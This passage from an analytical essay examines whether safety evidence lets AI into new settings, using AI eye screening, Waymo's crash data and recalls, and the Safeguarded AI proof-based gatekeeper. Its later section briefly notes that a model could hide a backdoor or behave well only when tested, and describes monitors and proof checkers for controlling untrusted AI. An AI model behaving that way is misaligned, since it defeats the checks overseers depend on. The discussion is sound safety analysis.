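Payment is part of the explanation. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes the several further steps needed after the trial before insurers would pay. The American Diabetes Association accepted autonomous AI in its standards of care in 2020, citing the evidence on safety and effectiveness. The organisation that sets quality measures for US health plans also changed its wording. Good evidence therefore helped with payment as well as approval, but more slowly.

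In 2021 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, set its rate at $45.36 per examination, while the median rate that private insurers negotiated was $127.81, according to Fortune (2024). If each examination costs a clinic $30 in fees and staff time, and the camera and computer systems cost $15,000 a year, the clinic breaks even at 154 examinations a year at the private rate but needs 977 at the Medicare rate. A small practice might never see that many patients with diabetes. Another trial showing that the system is accurate would not change this. Canada has no billing rate for AI screening, so researchers who recently estimated its costs there had to use the American rate, as AJMC (2026) reports.

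Installation is slow too. Stanford's health system needed about a year to connect the technology to its computers and check its cybersecurity, and Fortune adds that staff had to learn to take photographs the AI could read. Liability is a smaller worry with this product because the manufacturer accepts it by contract, but *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. With other products, a doctor who acts on the AI's answer may have to bear the risk.

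Doubts about performance also remain. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* reviewed 18 studies of AI eye screening from 10 countries. The most common topic was diagnostic performance among technical factors, clinical efficiency among healthcare system factors, and education among staff factors. A count of topics doesn't measure how much each barrier matters, but lack of confidence is evidently one of several.

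Some of the doubt is reasonable because products differ so much. By 2026 three such systems had FDA clearance: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, the last of which went through three pivotal studies (*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*). A 2026 review in Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. In London, researchers tried eight systems approved for sale in Europe on about 200,000 routine screening visits. The systems wrongly flagged between 4% and 61% of healthy patients, and would remove between 26% and 77% of visits from the queue for human graders in England.

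Measured accuracy also depends on how a study counts photographs the AI can't read. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the system with an ophthalmologist's examination, and every measure of its accuracy fell once patients with missing or unusable images were included. It is therefore reasonable for a hospital to want its own trial before buying. Surveys cited by Retinal Physician also found that patients and practitioners support AI screening as long as humans keep oversight, but autonomous systems are designed to work without it.

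Low uptake of AI screening means that fewer patients have their eyes examined. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, 100% of those offered AI screening at their clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist in the usual way. Most clinics that don't use the system probably lack money or time more than evidence that it works.

### Where doubt is not the obstacle

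Eye screening is a demanding use of AI, and most organisations that do without AI have never faced a question like the FDA's. When the US Census Bureau surveyed businesses in late 2023 and early 2024, the most common reason for not using AI was that it didn't apply to the business. A roofing company that sees no use for AI isn't waiting for evidence that it's safe. The survey is old for this field, and firms may have since found uses they couldn't see then. It is also weak evidence about power stations or hospitals, since most businesses are small and do nothing so dangerous. But it is a reason to doubt any general claim that people aren't using AI because they don't trust it.

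In other settings, people use AI without waiting for confidence in it. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, none of which contained a large language model. Yet people commonly ask general chatbots about their symptoms and medicines. No regulator had to approve this use in the way the FDA approved IDx-DR, because the companies offer a general product and users choose what to ask it.

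IDx-DR makes a decision that nobody checks, whereas a chatbot could be said to only give information. This distinction is fair when a doctor reads the chatbot's answer. It is much weaker when a worried person reads the answer alone and decides not to go to hospital, because the only check is then the judgement of someone who asked because they didn't know whether to go.

### Do decision-makers wait?

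The halt assumption is that decision-makers wait until someone has solved the safety problems they recognise. The FDA's treatment of eye screening supports it, as does the commission's forecast about leaders who won't adopt unreliable systems. AI companies have also sometimes paused their own work over safety problems.

However, the FDA could enforce the wait, because selling an unauthorised diagnostic device was illegal. Many uses of AI don't need a regulator's approval, and in those cases the person who decides whether to wait is often the one who loses by waiting.

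The deployment rule can include this pressure. Let R be what a decision-maker expects to lose on each use by waiting, for example because a rival gets there first. The decision-maker will then deploy if

B + R > p × L.

In the electricity company example, each command brings a benefit of 10 units and each failure a loss of 1,000,000. If the model fails once in 50,000 commands, the expected loss is 20 units per command, so a company under no pressure will keep it off the grid. Safety research that reduces failures to one in 200,000 lowers the expected loss to 5, so the company deploys the model. But if waiting would cost the company 15 units per command, it would have used the model even before the research, because the benefit of 10 plus the 15 saved by not waiting is more than the expected loss of 20. The research would still prevent three quarters of the failures, which is a large benefit,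 but it wouldn't widen the deployment set.

Both documents that argue for interpretability predict this sort of pressure. The Federation of American Scientists memo predicts that policymakers will have to either deploy powerful but opaque systems or slow down and fall behind. If they might choose to deploy, opacity doesn't reliably keep AI out. Amodei goes further and expects that if the United States and China reach powerful AI at the same time, geopolitical incentives will make any slowdown "essentially impossible", even though he calls it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how such powerful systems work.

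His two claims are consistent if they concern different decision-makers. A bank that would have to pay for its own mistakes may well refuse an opaque model today, while a government that fears a rival more than the model may accept one. But together the claims are a problem for the argument, because people may be least willing to wait for assurance about the systems that need it most. Amodei guesses that interpretability will become reliable in 5–10 years, but thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

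In July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced a contract worth up to $200 million with Elon Musk's company xAI, about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had publicly posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. The department also announced such contracts with Anthropic and Google. The national security commission had predicted that leaders of this kind of institution would not adopt unpredictable AI.

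The example is limited evidence because xAI had already apologised and said it had fixed the cause, so the department may have considered the problem solved. The contract was also for developing uses of AI in national security, and signing it didn't put Grok in charge of anything dangerous. Even so, the public failure didn't delay the purchase long enough for anyone outside to confirm the fix. Microsoft's release of Sydney, described earlier, is a similar case. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show that the halt assumption isn't a general rule. It is most plausible where a regulator can refuse approval in advance, or where those who decide would bear most of the loss themselves.

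### Three kinds of setting

Settings therefore fall into three groups, according to what is keeping AI out, if anything is.

| Kind of setting | Example | What safety evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for want of confidence | Eye screening with no doctor checking, before 2018 | Open the setting |
| Closed for other reasons | Eye screening in a clinic that would lose money on it | Little, unless it also changes the law or the price |
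| Open without assurance | Health questions to a general chatbot | Make existing use safer, or give a reason to restrict it |

The argument that safety research expands the settings in which AI can be deployed applies to the first group. That group probably includes language models that make safety decisions about industrial machinery, since the official advice against using them is based on their tendency to produce plausible falsehoods. Opaque mortgage models belong in the second group, but interpretability research might still make them deployable by giving lenders the reasons they owe applicants.

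More than one obstacle can keep AI out of a setting, and removing one can move the setting from one group to another. Before 2018 an American clinic lacked both the FDA's permission to use IDx-DR and a good way to get paid for it. The trial removed only the first obstacle, which is why it made a difference to so few patients. Anyone who wants to know which settings a piece of safety research will open to AI should therefore ask what would still keep AI out if everyone believed the results.

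## How much evidence a new setting demands: driverless cars

A few hundred patients were enough to show how often the eye-screening system missed a case. Driverless cars are a harder test of premise 2, that safety research can supply the evidence. Serious crashes are so rare, even with human drivers, that a developer can test a car for years without learning how often it will kill someone.

### The rule of three

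Suppose a system has run n times and has never failed. It may be very reliable, or it may have been lucky. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

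When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

The *rule of three* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n runs with no failure. A system that fails more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of completing n runs without a failure.

In the earlier example, the electricity company could let its model control the grid only if fewer than 1 in 100,000 commands failed. To show this by testing, the company needs about 300,000 commands in a row without a failure, which takes ten months at 1,000 commands a day. If one command fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the company needs about 474,000 commands in total. For the customer letters, where the limit was 1 in 10, about 30 good drafts in a row are enough.

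Combining this with the deployment rule, p < B / L, gives

n > 3 × L / B.

The number of clean tests needed grows in proportion to the damage a failure would do, so testing takes longest in the settings where people most want evidence.

### Counting road deaths

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they started from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. The cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. According to GlobalSpec, the most that any developer had driven by 2016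 was about 1.3 million miles.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers can take much longer. Suppose their true death rate is 20% lower. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 54 deaths and the cars in about 43. That difference of 11 is barely large enough to distinguish from chance at 95% confidence (1.645 × √43 ≈ 11). The hundred cars would need more than 200 years to drive that far.

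Injuries are easier to study because there are more of them. RAND put the 2015 US rate at 78 per 100 million miles, so under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match it. But that was about three times as far as anyone had test-driven them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe before people use them. Developers also need simulators, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, and some researchers hope to use mathematical proof.

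By the end of June 2026, cars from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is almost exactly RAND's distance, and earlier in the year Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover that distance in 16 months. But Waymo got most of this evidence by running a taxi service, so it came after deployment. The evidence also doesn't settle the question of deaths. RAND's figure assumes that nobody dies, and one death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate figure for them.

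### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that the system stays the same, and that test conditions resemble real use. All three assumptions are doubtful for driverless cars.

Cars in the same fleet run the same software, so they tend to make the same mistakes. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. If the electricity company's commands came in batches of ten that always succeeded or failed together, its 300,000 tests would count as only 30,000 independent tests. The upper bound on its failure rate would then be 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.

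Waymo also keeps changing its software. In December 2025 it recalled cars that had driven past stopped school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the one of 5 November. Miles driven under earlier releases could not have revealed a fault introduced in August. At the 2 million miles a week reported by NPR, the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in those 11 weeks, less than a tenth of RAND's distance. Discarding all earlier evidence after every update would be too strict, since much of the software carries over, but it is hard to say how much of that evidence still counts.

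The last assumption fails most obviously when a car enters a new setting. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that a model's accuracy on test data can lead to overconfidence, because it rests on the assumption that most future data will resemble the data already seen. Waymo's published crash comparison, for instance, comes from cities with no appreciable snow, so it isn't evidence about driving in a Boston winter.

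Insurers have to put a number on this problem, because they must set a price before a car has driven in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a preprint, estimates a city's crash rate by combining its own record with the average across cities. In its simplest form the method is

log(estimate) = log(average) + Z × [log(own rate) − log(average)],

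where Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1).

N is the number of crashes in the city so far, and τ measures how much cities really differ. The weight Z rises from near 0 to near 1 as the city's own record grows.

Jang applied a fuller version to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas and found weights between 0.12 and 0.46. Suppose the average is 5 crashes per million miles and one city has had 10. With a weight of 0.46, the city's estimate is 6.9. With a weight of 0.12, it is 5.4, so most of the city's excess crashes count as bad luck. A city where Waymo has never driven has a weight of zero, so its estimate comes entirely from other places.

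It would make sense to give more weight to evidence from similar cities than from different ones. Jang trained a model to measure similarity from data such as road layouts and crash histories, but calculated that its advantage would be detectable only with about twelve cities. Four cities are too few to tell whether the right ones are being compared.

### The operational design domain

Developers deal with the problem by limiting where their cars may go. A vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds and areas in which it may drive. It is a deployment set written down in advance, and a developer can change one condition without changing the others.

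In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. after 19 incidents in which they passed the district's stopped buses.

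A safety claim for a driverless car has to specify the domain it covers, and the human performance used for comparison has to be specific to that domain too. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes tailoring human benchmarks to particular domains, and acknowledges that nobody had yet found a fully satisfactory set of measures.

### The evidence at each stage of Waymo's expansion

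Waymo enters a new city in stages. Its cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel, then with no driver and only employees as passengers, and finally with members of the public as passengers. Waymo described driverless testing on Dallas freeways as the last step before offering freeway rides there. Its published evidence has usually covered the stage before the one it was entering.

| Step | Evidence published around that time | What remained unknown |
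|---|---|---|
| Driverless public rides near Phoenix, 2020 | 6.1 million miles with a trained operator in the car | How often serious crashes would happen |
| First million driverless miles, early 2023 | Two collisions serious enough to report to the police | Whether the cars were safer than the average driver |
| Freeway rides, 2025 | A peer-reviewed crash comparison over 56.7 million miles, against human driving off freeways | How the cars compared with people on freeways |
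| Driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, November 2026 | A crash comparison over 271.3 million miles in five areas | Crash rates in the other ten |

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges the first gap. It says 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rates of minor crashes, which happen much more often than serious ones.

The million-mile result in 2023 was also weaker evidence than it might seem. In the United States, about 3.3 vehicles are in crashes recorded by police for every million miles driven. A fleet that crashed at exactly this rate would still have two or fewer such crashes in its first million miles about 36% of the time. Waymo (2023) therefore also relied on other evidence, including collision-avoidance tests and reconstructions of fatal crashes. In simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software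 avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

Waymo also writes a safety case before it releases a new configuration, although safety cases have their own weaknesses. The company may therefore have known much more than the public crash figures show. But outsiders had no comparable crash study of freeway driving, and they still don't. Waymo leaves freeways out of its 2026 figures because it has driven too few miles on them.

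### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Crash comparisons are easy to get wrong because a driverless car company has to report minor bumps that a human driver might never mention. Waymo's researchers therefore concentrate on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, and on those that cause serious injury or death. They take data on Waymo's crashes from mandatory reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and count them regardless of who was at fault.

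The researchers calculate the crash rate for human drivers from police records and traffic data for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for this.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the two main papers. The first, published in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The second covered 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into 11 types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Both appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Waymo uses the same methods for the figures on its website, the latest of which run to June 2026.

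| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row comes from very few crashes. Waymo's published differences imply that it had 3, while human drivers would have had about 58. A true average of 8 or 9 could plausibly produce 3 crashes by chance, but an average of 58 could not. The reductions also vary by type of crash. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, but the reduction in rear-end injury crashes was smaller, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

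These results depend heavily on the benchmark, which is why critics pay so much attention to the choice of comparison group. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco comparison but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's 0.67 is not far below RAND's national figure of 78 injuries per 100 million miles (0.78 per million), but comparing the two is unfair because RAND's figure counts injured people instead of crashed vehicles and includes freeways and country roads.

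Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the area, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a taxi might prefer a comparison with sober professionals. Waymo says there are no suitable public data on taxi drivers, and it can't adjust for the time of day because it lacks hourly data on human mileage. However, professionals would need a rate of injury crashes 82% below the average to match Waymo's, which is a large gap for a better comparison group to close.

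Waymo's cars are also newer than most. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, examined insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. It found nine claims for property damage and two for injury, rates 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers. Compared with human drivers of recent cars, Waymo's rates were still 86% and 90% lower, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The adjustment for unreported crashes matters more, but Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes without it.

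Company authorship is a more serious concern, since Waymo sells the product its researchers are assessing. Waymo publishes its data, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that two independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. But the results still depend partly on the company, which supplies the mileage and classes a crash's severity as unknown if it can't get the police report in time. If three such crashes turned out to be serious, the number of serious crashes would double to six, still about 90% below the benchmark.

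There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the city streets the company has studied. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads mapped beforehand, which is a good reason not to apply the results elsewhere.

More driving can still mean more crashes in total. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The newspaper's analysis found that the crash rate per mile was falling, though.

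### Failures without crashes

Passing a stopped school bus is illegal because a child may be crossing the road. In one of the Austin incidents, a Waymo car passed a stopped bus just after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The cars normally stopped or slowed, but could then set off again too early because Waymo had designed them to avoid holding up buses. Nobody was hurt, so none of these incidents raised the injury rate.

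Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025, and its safety chief said the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the violations happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, although Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child.

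The freeway problem followed a similar course. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, after at least 13 cases of cars driving onto closed highways, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports. The company then changed the software and resumed freeway rides. The incident with the three cars in the construction zone followed on 5 November, and the next day another Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

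On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway driving in the rest of the country. On 19 November it filed two more recalls and was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

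A car that drives at speed into a place where people are working on foot can kill several of them, so the loss L is large and even a small probability p matters. Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents on the California freeway involved no collisions or injuries. But deaths are too rare for a regulator to judge the risk by counting them, so it has to pay attention to near misses.

The DMV's response also fits the idea of a deployment setting, because it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but let them keep driving on city streets. The cars can be much safer than human drivers on those streets and still not be fit for a freeway with roadworks.

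### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares the two, using mileage and crash reports filed with state and federal regulators. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise's had 58.6 during its pilot and 63.9 after full deployment began. Human Uber drivers had 15.5, though they may not have reported minor bumps that the companies had to report.

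Waymo had about 14 crashes and Cruise about 44. These counts are small, but at Waymo's rate Cruise would have had about 10, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap. The companies may have driven at different times or in different parts of the city, which could explain some of it.

Cruise lost its California permits in October 2023, after a crash and a dispute over what the company had disclosed about it. Regulators had let Cruise reach full deployment despite its high crash rate, even though they had the reports needed to calculate that rate. The dispute mattered because regulators depend on companies for much of their information, and a regulator that stops trusting a company's account of one crash has reason to doubt its other evidence too.

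The Los Angeles Times notes that Tesla also claims its robotaxis are safer than human drivers. To check this as they can check Waymo's claim, outsiders would need the number of miles the cars drove unsupervised in each city and a human benchmark for the same roads. Crash reports alone are not enough. Jang used federal crash reports for Waymo but had to take the mileage from the company's own disclosures. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after it launched in Austin, before anyone could have measured its crash rate.

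### What opened the roads

Waymo's history fits poorly with premise 3, that decision-makers wait for good evidence. The company carried the public without a driver before anyone could measure its rate of serious crashes, and it started freeway rides without a published freeway comparison. The most convincing evidence came from these deployments, although ideally it would have been available beforehand to justify them.

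Waymo cites another RAND study to defend introducing driverless cars before the technology is perfect. The study modelled introducing the cars when they are only slightly safer than people, compared this with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that the earlier introduction prevents more harm. But this depends on the cars being slightly safer when they are introduced, and according to Kalra and Paddock's calculations, nobody can establish such a small difference in deaths by test driving beforehand.

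Evidence probably helped Waymo more when it expanded from one city to the next. Each service produced data from millions of miles of driving, which was relevant, though not perfectly, to the next city's streets. Good results may also have reassured officials and passengers, but nobody has measured how much difference this made.

Engineering and money would have slowed the expansion even if everyone had believed the results. Waymo has to map a city, supply it with cars, test them there and adapt its software to handle new situations, such as floods or police officers directing traffic. If lack of confidence had been the only obstacle, the company could have opened in dozens of similar cities at once when its 2025 paper came out. Its published safety data don't include the cost of a ride, so they can't show how much of the delay was financial.

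Regulation had its clearest effect in November 2026, when the California DMV banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways. The DMV will reconsider the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This fits the halt assumption, but the ban came only after the cars had been on the freeways and an earlier fix had failed.

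The DMV's public statements don't include a pass mark. If the DMV wanted to be confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with a closed freeway lane would go wrong, it would need 3,000 encounters without a mistake, by the rule of three. Waymo can collect these more safely than its earlier evidence, because it plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. A specialist who takes over in time could prevent a death, and Waymo can still count the mistake as evidence.

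The electricity company could do something similar by having an engineer approve each of the model's commands during testing. But if it then removed the engineer and learned about the remaining faults from experience, as Waymo did on city streets, one of those faults might black out a city. Gradual deployment is a reasonable way to gather evidence only when each failure would do limited damage.

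## Mathematical guarantees as a route into critical infrastructure

An electricity company needs evidence that an AI controller is safe before letting it run the grid, and ordinary testing would take too long to provide it. Safeguarded AI, a research programme that ARIA has backed with £59 million, set out to provide this evidence through mathematical proof. Of the large projects in this area, it is the most openly based on the idea that better safety evidence will let people use AI in more places.

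*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, aimed for a demonstration in at least one narrow area, such as balancing electricity grids or planning clinical trials. AI with a safety guarantee would have to beat existing methods in a market where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple also wanted an organisation to keep using such a system in its real operations, which would have tested the claim directly.

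Dalrymple chose applications in areas where unreliability was already a serious barrier to AI, rather than assuming it was a barrier everywhere. Each area also had to be one that scientists understood in principle and could measure, and where tiny differences at the start would not make the outcome unpredictable. Power grids meet these requirements fairly well, but giving people advice about their lives does not.

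### Why the thesis rejected testing

Developers usually decide whether a model is safe to release by asking it a fixed set of questions and estimating how often it answers unsafely, or by hiring red-teamers. Dalrymple accepts that both methods find real problems, but he argues that finding none is weak evidence of safety, because users will phrase their requests differently or build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly. Red-teaming allows for more inventive tests than a fixed set of questions, but it is slow and can't cover everything.

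A test result is an average over the cases that somebody tried. Dalrymple wanted a limit that holds for every starting condition C in an infinite set I:

for every C in I, P(harm | C) ≤ p.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two further reasons to doubt tests. A model could contain a planted backdoor that is extremely hard to find without knowing the trigger. It might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much with either problem.

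This is too pessimistic if applied to all AI. The trial of the eye-screening system justified deploying it, because its failures were common enough to measure and no patient was trying to trick it. Dalrymple's argument is much stronger for general-purpose models, which strangers can ask to do anything, and for settings in which a single failure would be a disaster.

### How the gatekeeper works

Dalrymple's alternative is a *gatekeeper*, which lets an AI system act only within limits that people have agreed on. Building and running one takes five steps.

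1. Experts, with AI assistants, write a *world model*, a mathematical description of the part of the world that the system will affect. People review every change to it, much as programmers review code.
2. They write a *safety specification*, which defines the unacceptable outcomes in the same mathematical language and sets a limit on their probability.
3. Developers train a controller, and an AI system searches for a proof that it meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.
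4. A small, trusted program checks the proof.
5. The operator runs the controller with a monitor and a backup controller. The backup takes over when the system can't verify that the main controller's next action is safe. It performs worse, but its guarantee covers a wider range of conditions.

The fourth step lets people use an AI they don't trust. Finding the prime factors of a huge number is hard, but anyone can check an answer by multiplying. Proofs are similar, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. An untrustworthy AI might fail to find a proof, but it could not pass off a false one unless the checker had a fault.

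Dalrymple illustrates the specification with a limit of 1 in 10,000:

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

In a later version of the thesis, Dalrymple also accepts evidence weaker than a *sound bound*, a figure that the true risk cannot exceed if the world model is right. The programme would also consider estimates that approach the right answer with more computation, provided that developers search hard for the worst cases. Such an estimate may still be too low when the computation stops.

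### A proof for the power grid

Suppose two power stations supply a region with 500 megawatts (MW) each. Its operators now keep 1,000 MW in reserve, enough to replace both stations if they fail on the same day. An AI controller would save money by keeping only 600 MW, which covers the loss of either station but not both. In the world model, each station fails on at most one day in 200, whatever the weather, and the two fail independently.

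The company has to decide what "doing nothing" means. If it meant leaving the grid with no controller at all, there would be a blackout anyway, and the specification would hardly ever blame the AI. The sensible comparison is with the present operators. The AI then causes a blackout only when both stations fail, and the daily probability of this is at most

1/200 × 1/200 = 1/40,000.

That is below 1 in 10,000, so the controller passes.

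The limit also needs a time period, which Dalrymple's illustration leaves out. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per day allows a 3.6% chance of an AI-caused blackout each year. If the limit applied to each command instead, a controller that sends 1,000 commands a day could cause harm every ten days on average.

By the rule of three, the company would need 30,000 days (82 years) without an AI-caused blackout to demonstrate the daily limit by testing alone. But with 600 days of records without a failure, it could show that a station fails on no more than one day in 200, and the proof combines the figures for the two stations. The best thing about the method is that it relies on ordinary failures, which people can measure. Disasters often require several of these to happen together.

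The weak point is the assumption that the stations fail independently. Suppose both burn gas from the same pipeline, which fails on one day in 1,000. The AI will then cause blackouts at least ten times as often as the specification allows, even though the proof contains no mistake.

The company could assume nothing about how the failures are related and demand a proof that covers every possibility, including that the stations always fail together. In that case the risk would be 1 in 200, or 50 times the limit. The controller would not meet the limit, so the company would have to keep 1,000 MW in reserve and would save nothing. A cautious world model therefore has its own alignment tax. A monitor on the pipeline might allow a cheaper solution by calling in the backup controller when the pressure drops, but only if somebody has thought of the pipeline.

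### Can anyone trust the world model?

The main objection to this approach is that a proof is only as reliable as its model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a strong form of this objection, that the world is too complex to model accurately enough.

They reply that the calculation can include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

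(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is correct, but ε has to be tiny. A grid controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. To keep the daily risk below 1 in 10,000, the model must be wrong less than once in about 2.9 million steps, even if nothing else can go wrong. With only the model's track record as evidence, the company would need 30,000 days without an error to show this, the same number it needed to test the controller directly. The proof saves time only when people can check parts of the model separately, as with the two power stations.

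Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a dangerous AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a safety proof has to cover every path events could take, not just the one a plan relies on. The AI's model may also be in a form that nobody can read, but people have to be able to check the model a gatekeeper uses.

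The best reply from proponents of mathematical guarantees is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing. An inspector who reads that the stations are assumed to fail independently can ask whether they share a pipeline. Relying on a year of successful tests involves the same assumption, but nothing in the results would prompt the inspector to question it.

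People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. That avoids having to predict what anyone will do, but a controller that must be safe whatever people do may not be able to do much. Making no assumption about the power stations has the same drawback.

Ammann concedes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She hopes to train a *neural certificate* instead. One kind assigns a number to each state of the grid, and if the number always falls as the controller works, the grid must settle into a stable state. Finding such a certificate is hard, but checking it should be much easier. She also says that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications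 and assumptions, which people must still examine carefully.

### What HACMS proved and what attackers could not break

The best precedent comes from computer security. About a decade ago DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the results. Kathleen Fisher, who now heads ARIA, led HACMS, so this is an insider's account, but the tests were demanding.

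DARPA first gave professional attackers six weeks with the original vehicles, their source code and their documents. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the software was *memory safe*, which rules out many common attacks, and that it ignored any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. They also proved that it would eventually act on every valid message it received. The attackers had another six weeks with full access to the code and could not break in.

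The next test is more relevant to AI. The researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's main computer into two compartments, one for the critical software and one for an unverified camera program. seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system, and its designers had proved that it could keep the compartments apart. The attackers were given full administrator rights in the camera's compartment. During a flight, they destroyed the camera program but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flying. Boeing's engineers set up a full-size helicopter in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in the handling.

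Six weeks without a break-in is a test result, so it covers only the attacks that were tried. The proof covers every input as long as its assumptions hold, and attackers can look for places where they don't. In HACMS, the attackers could not test every assumption because the rules excluded attacks on the hardware and attacks that needed physical access.

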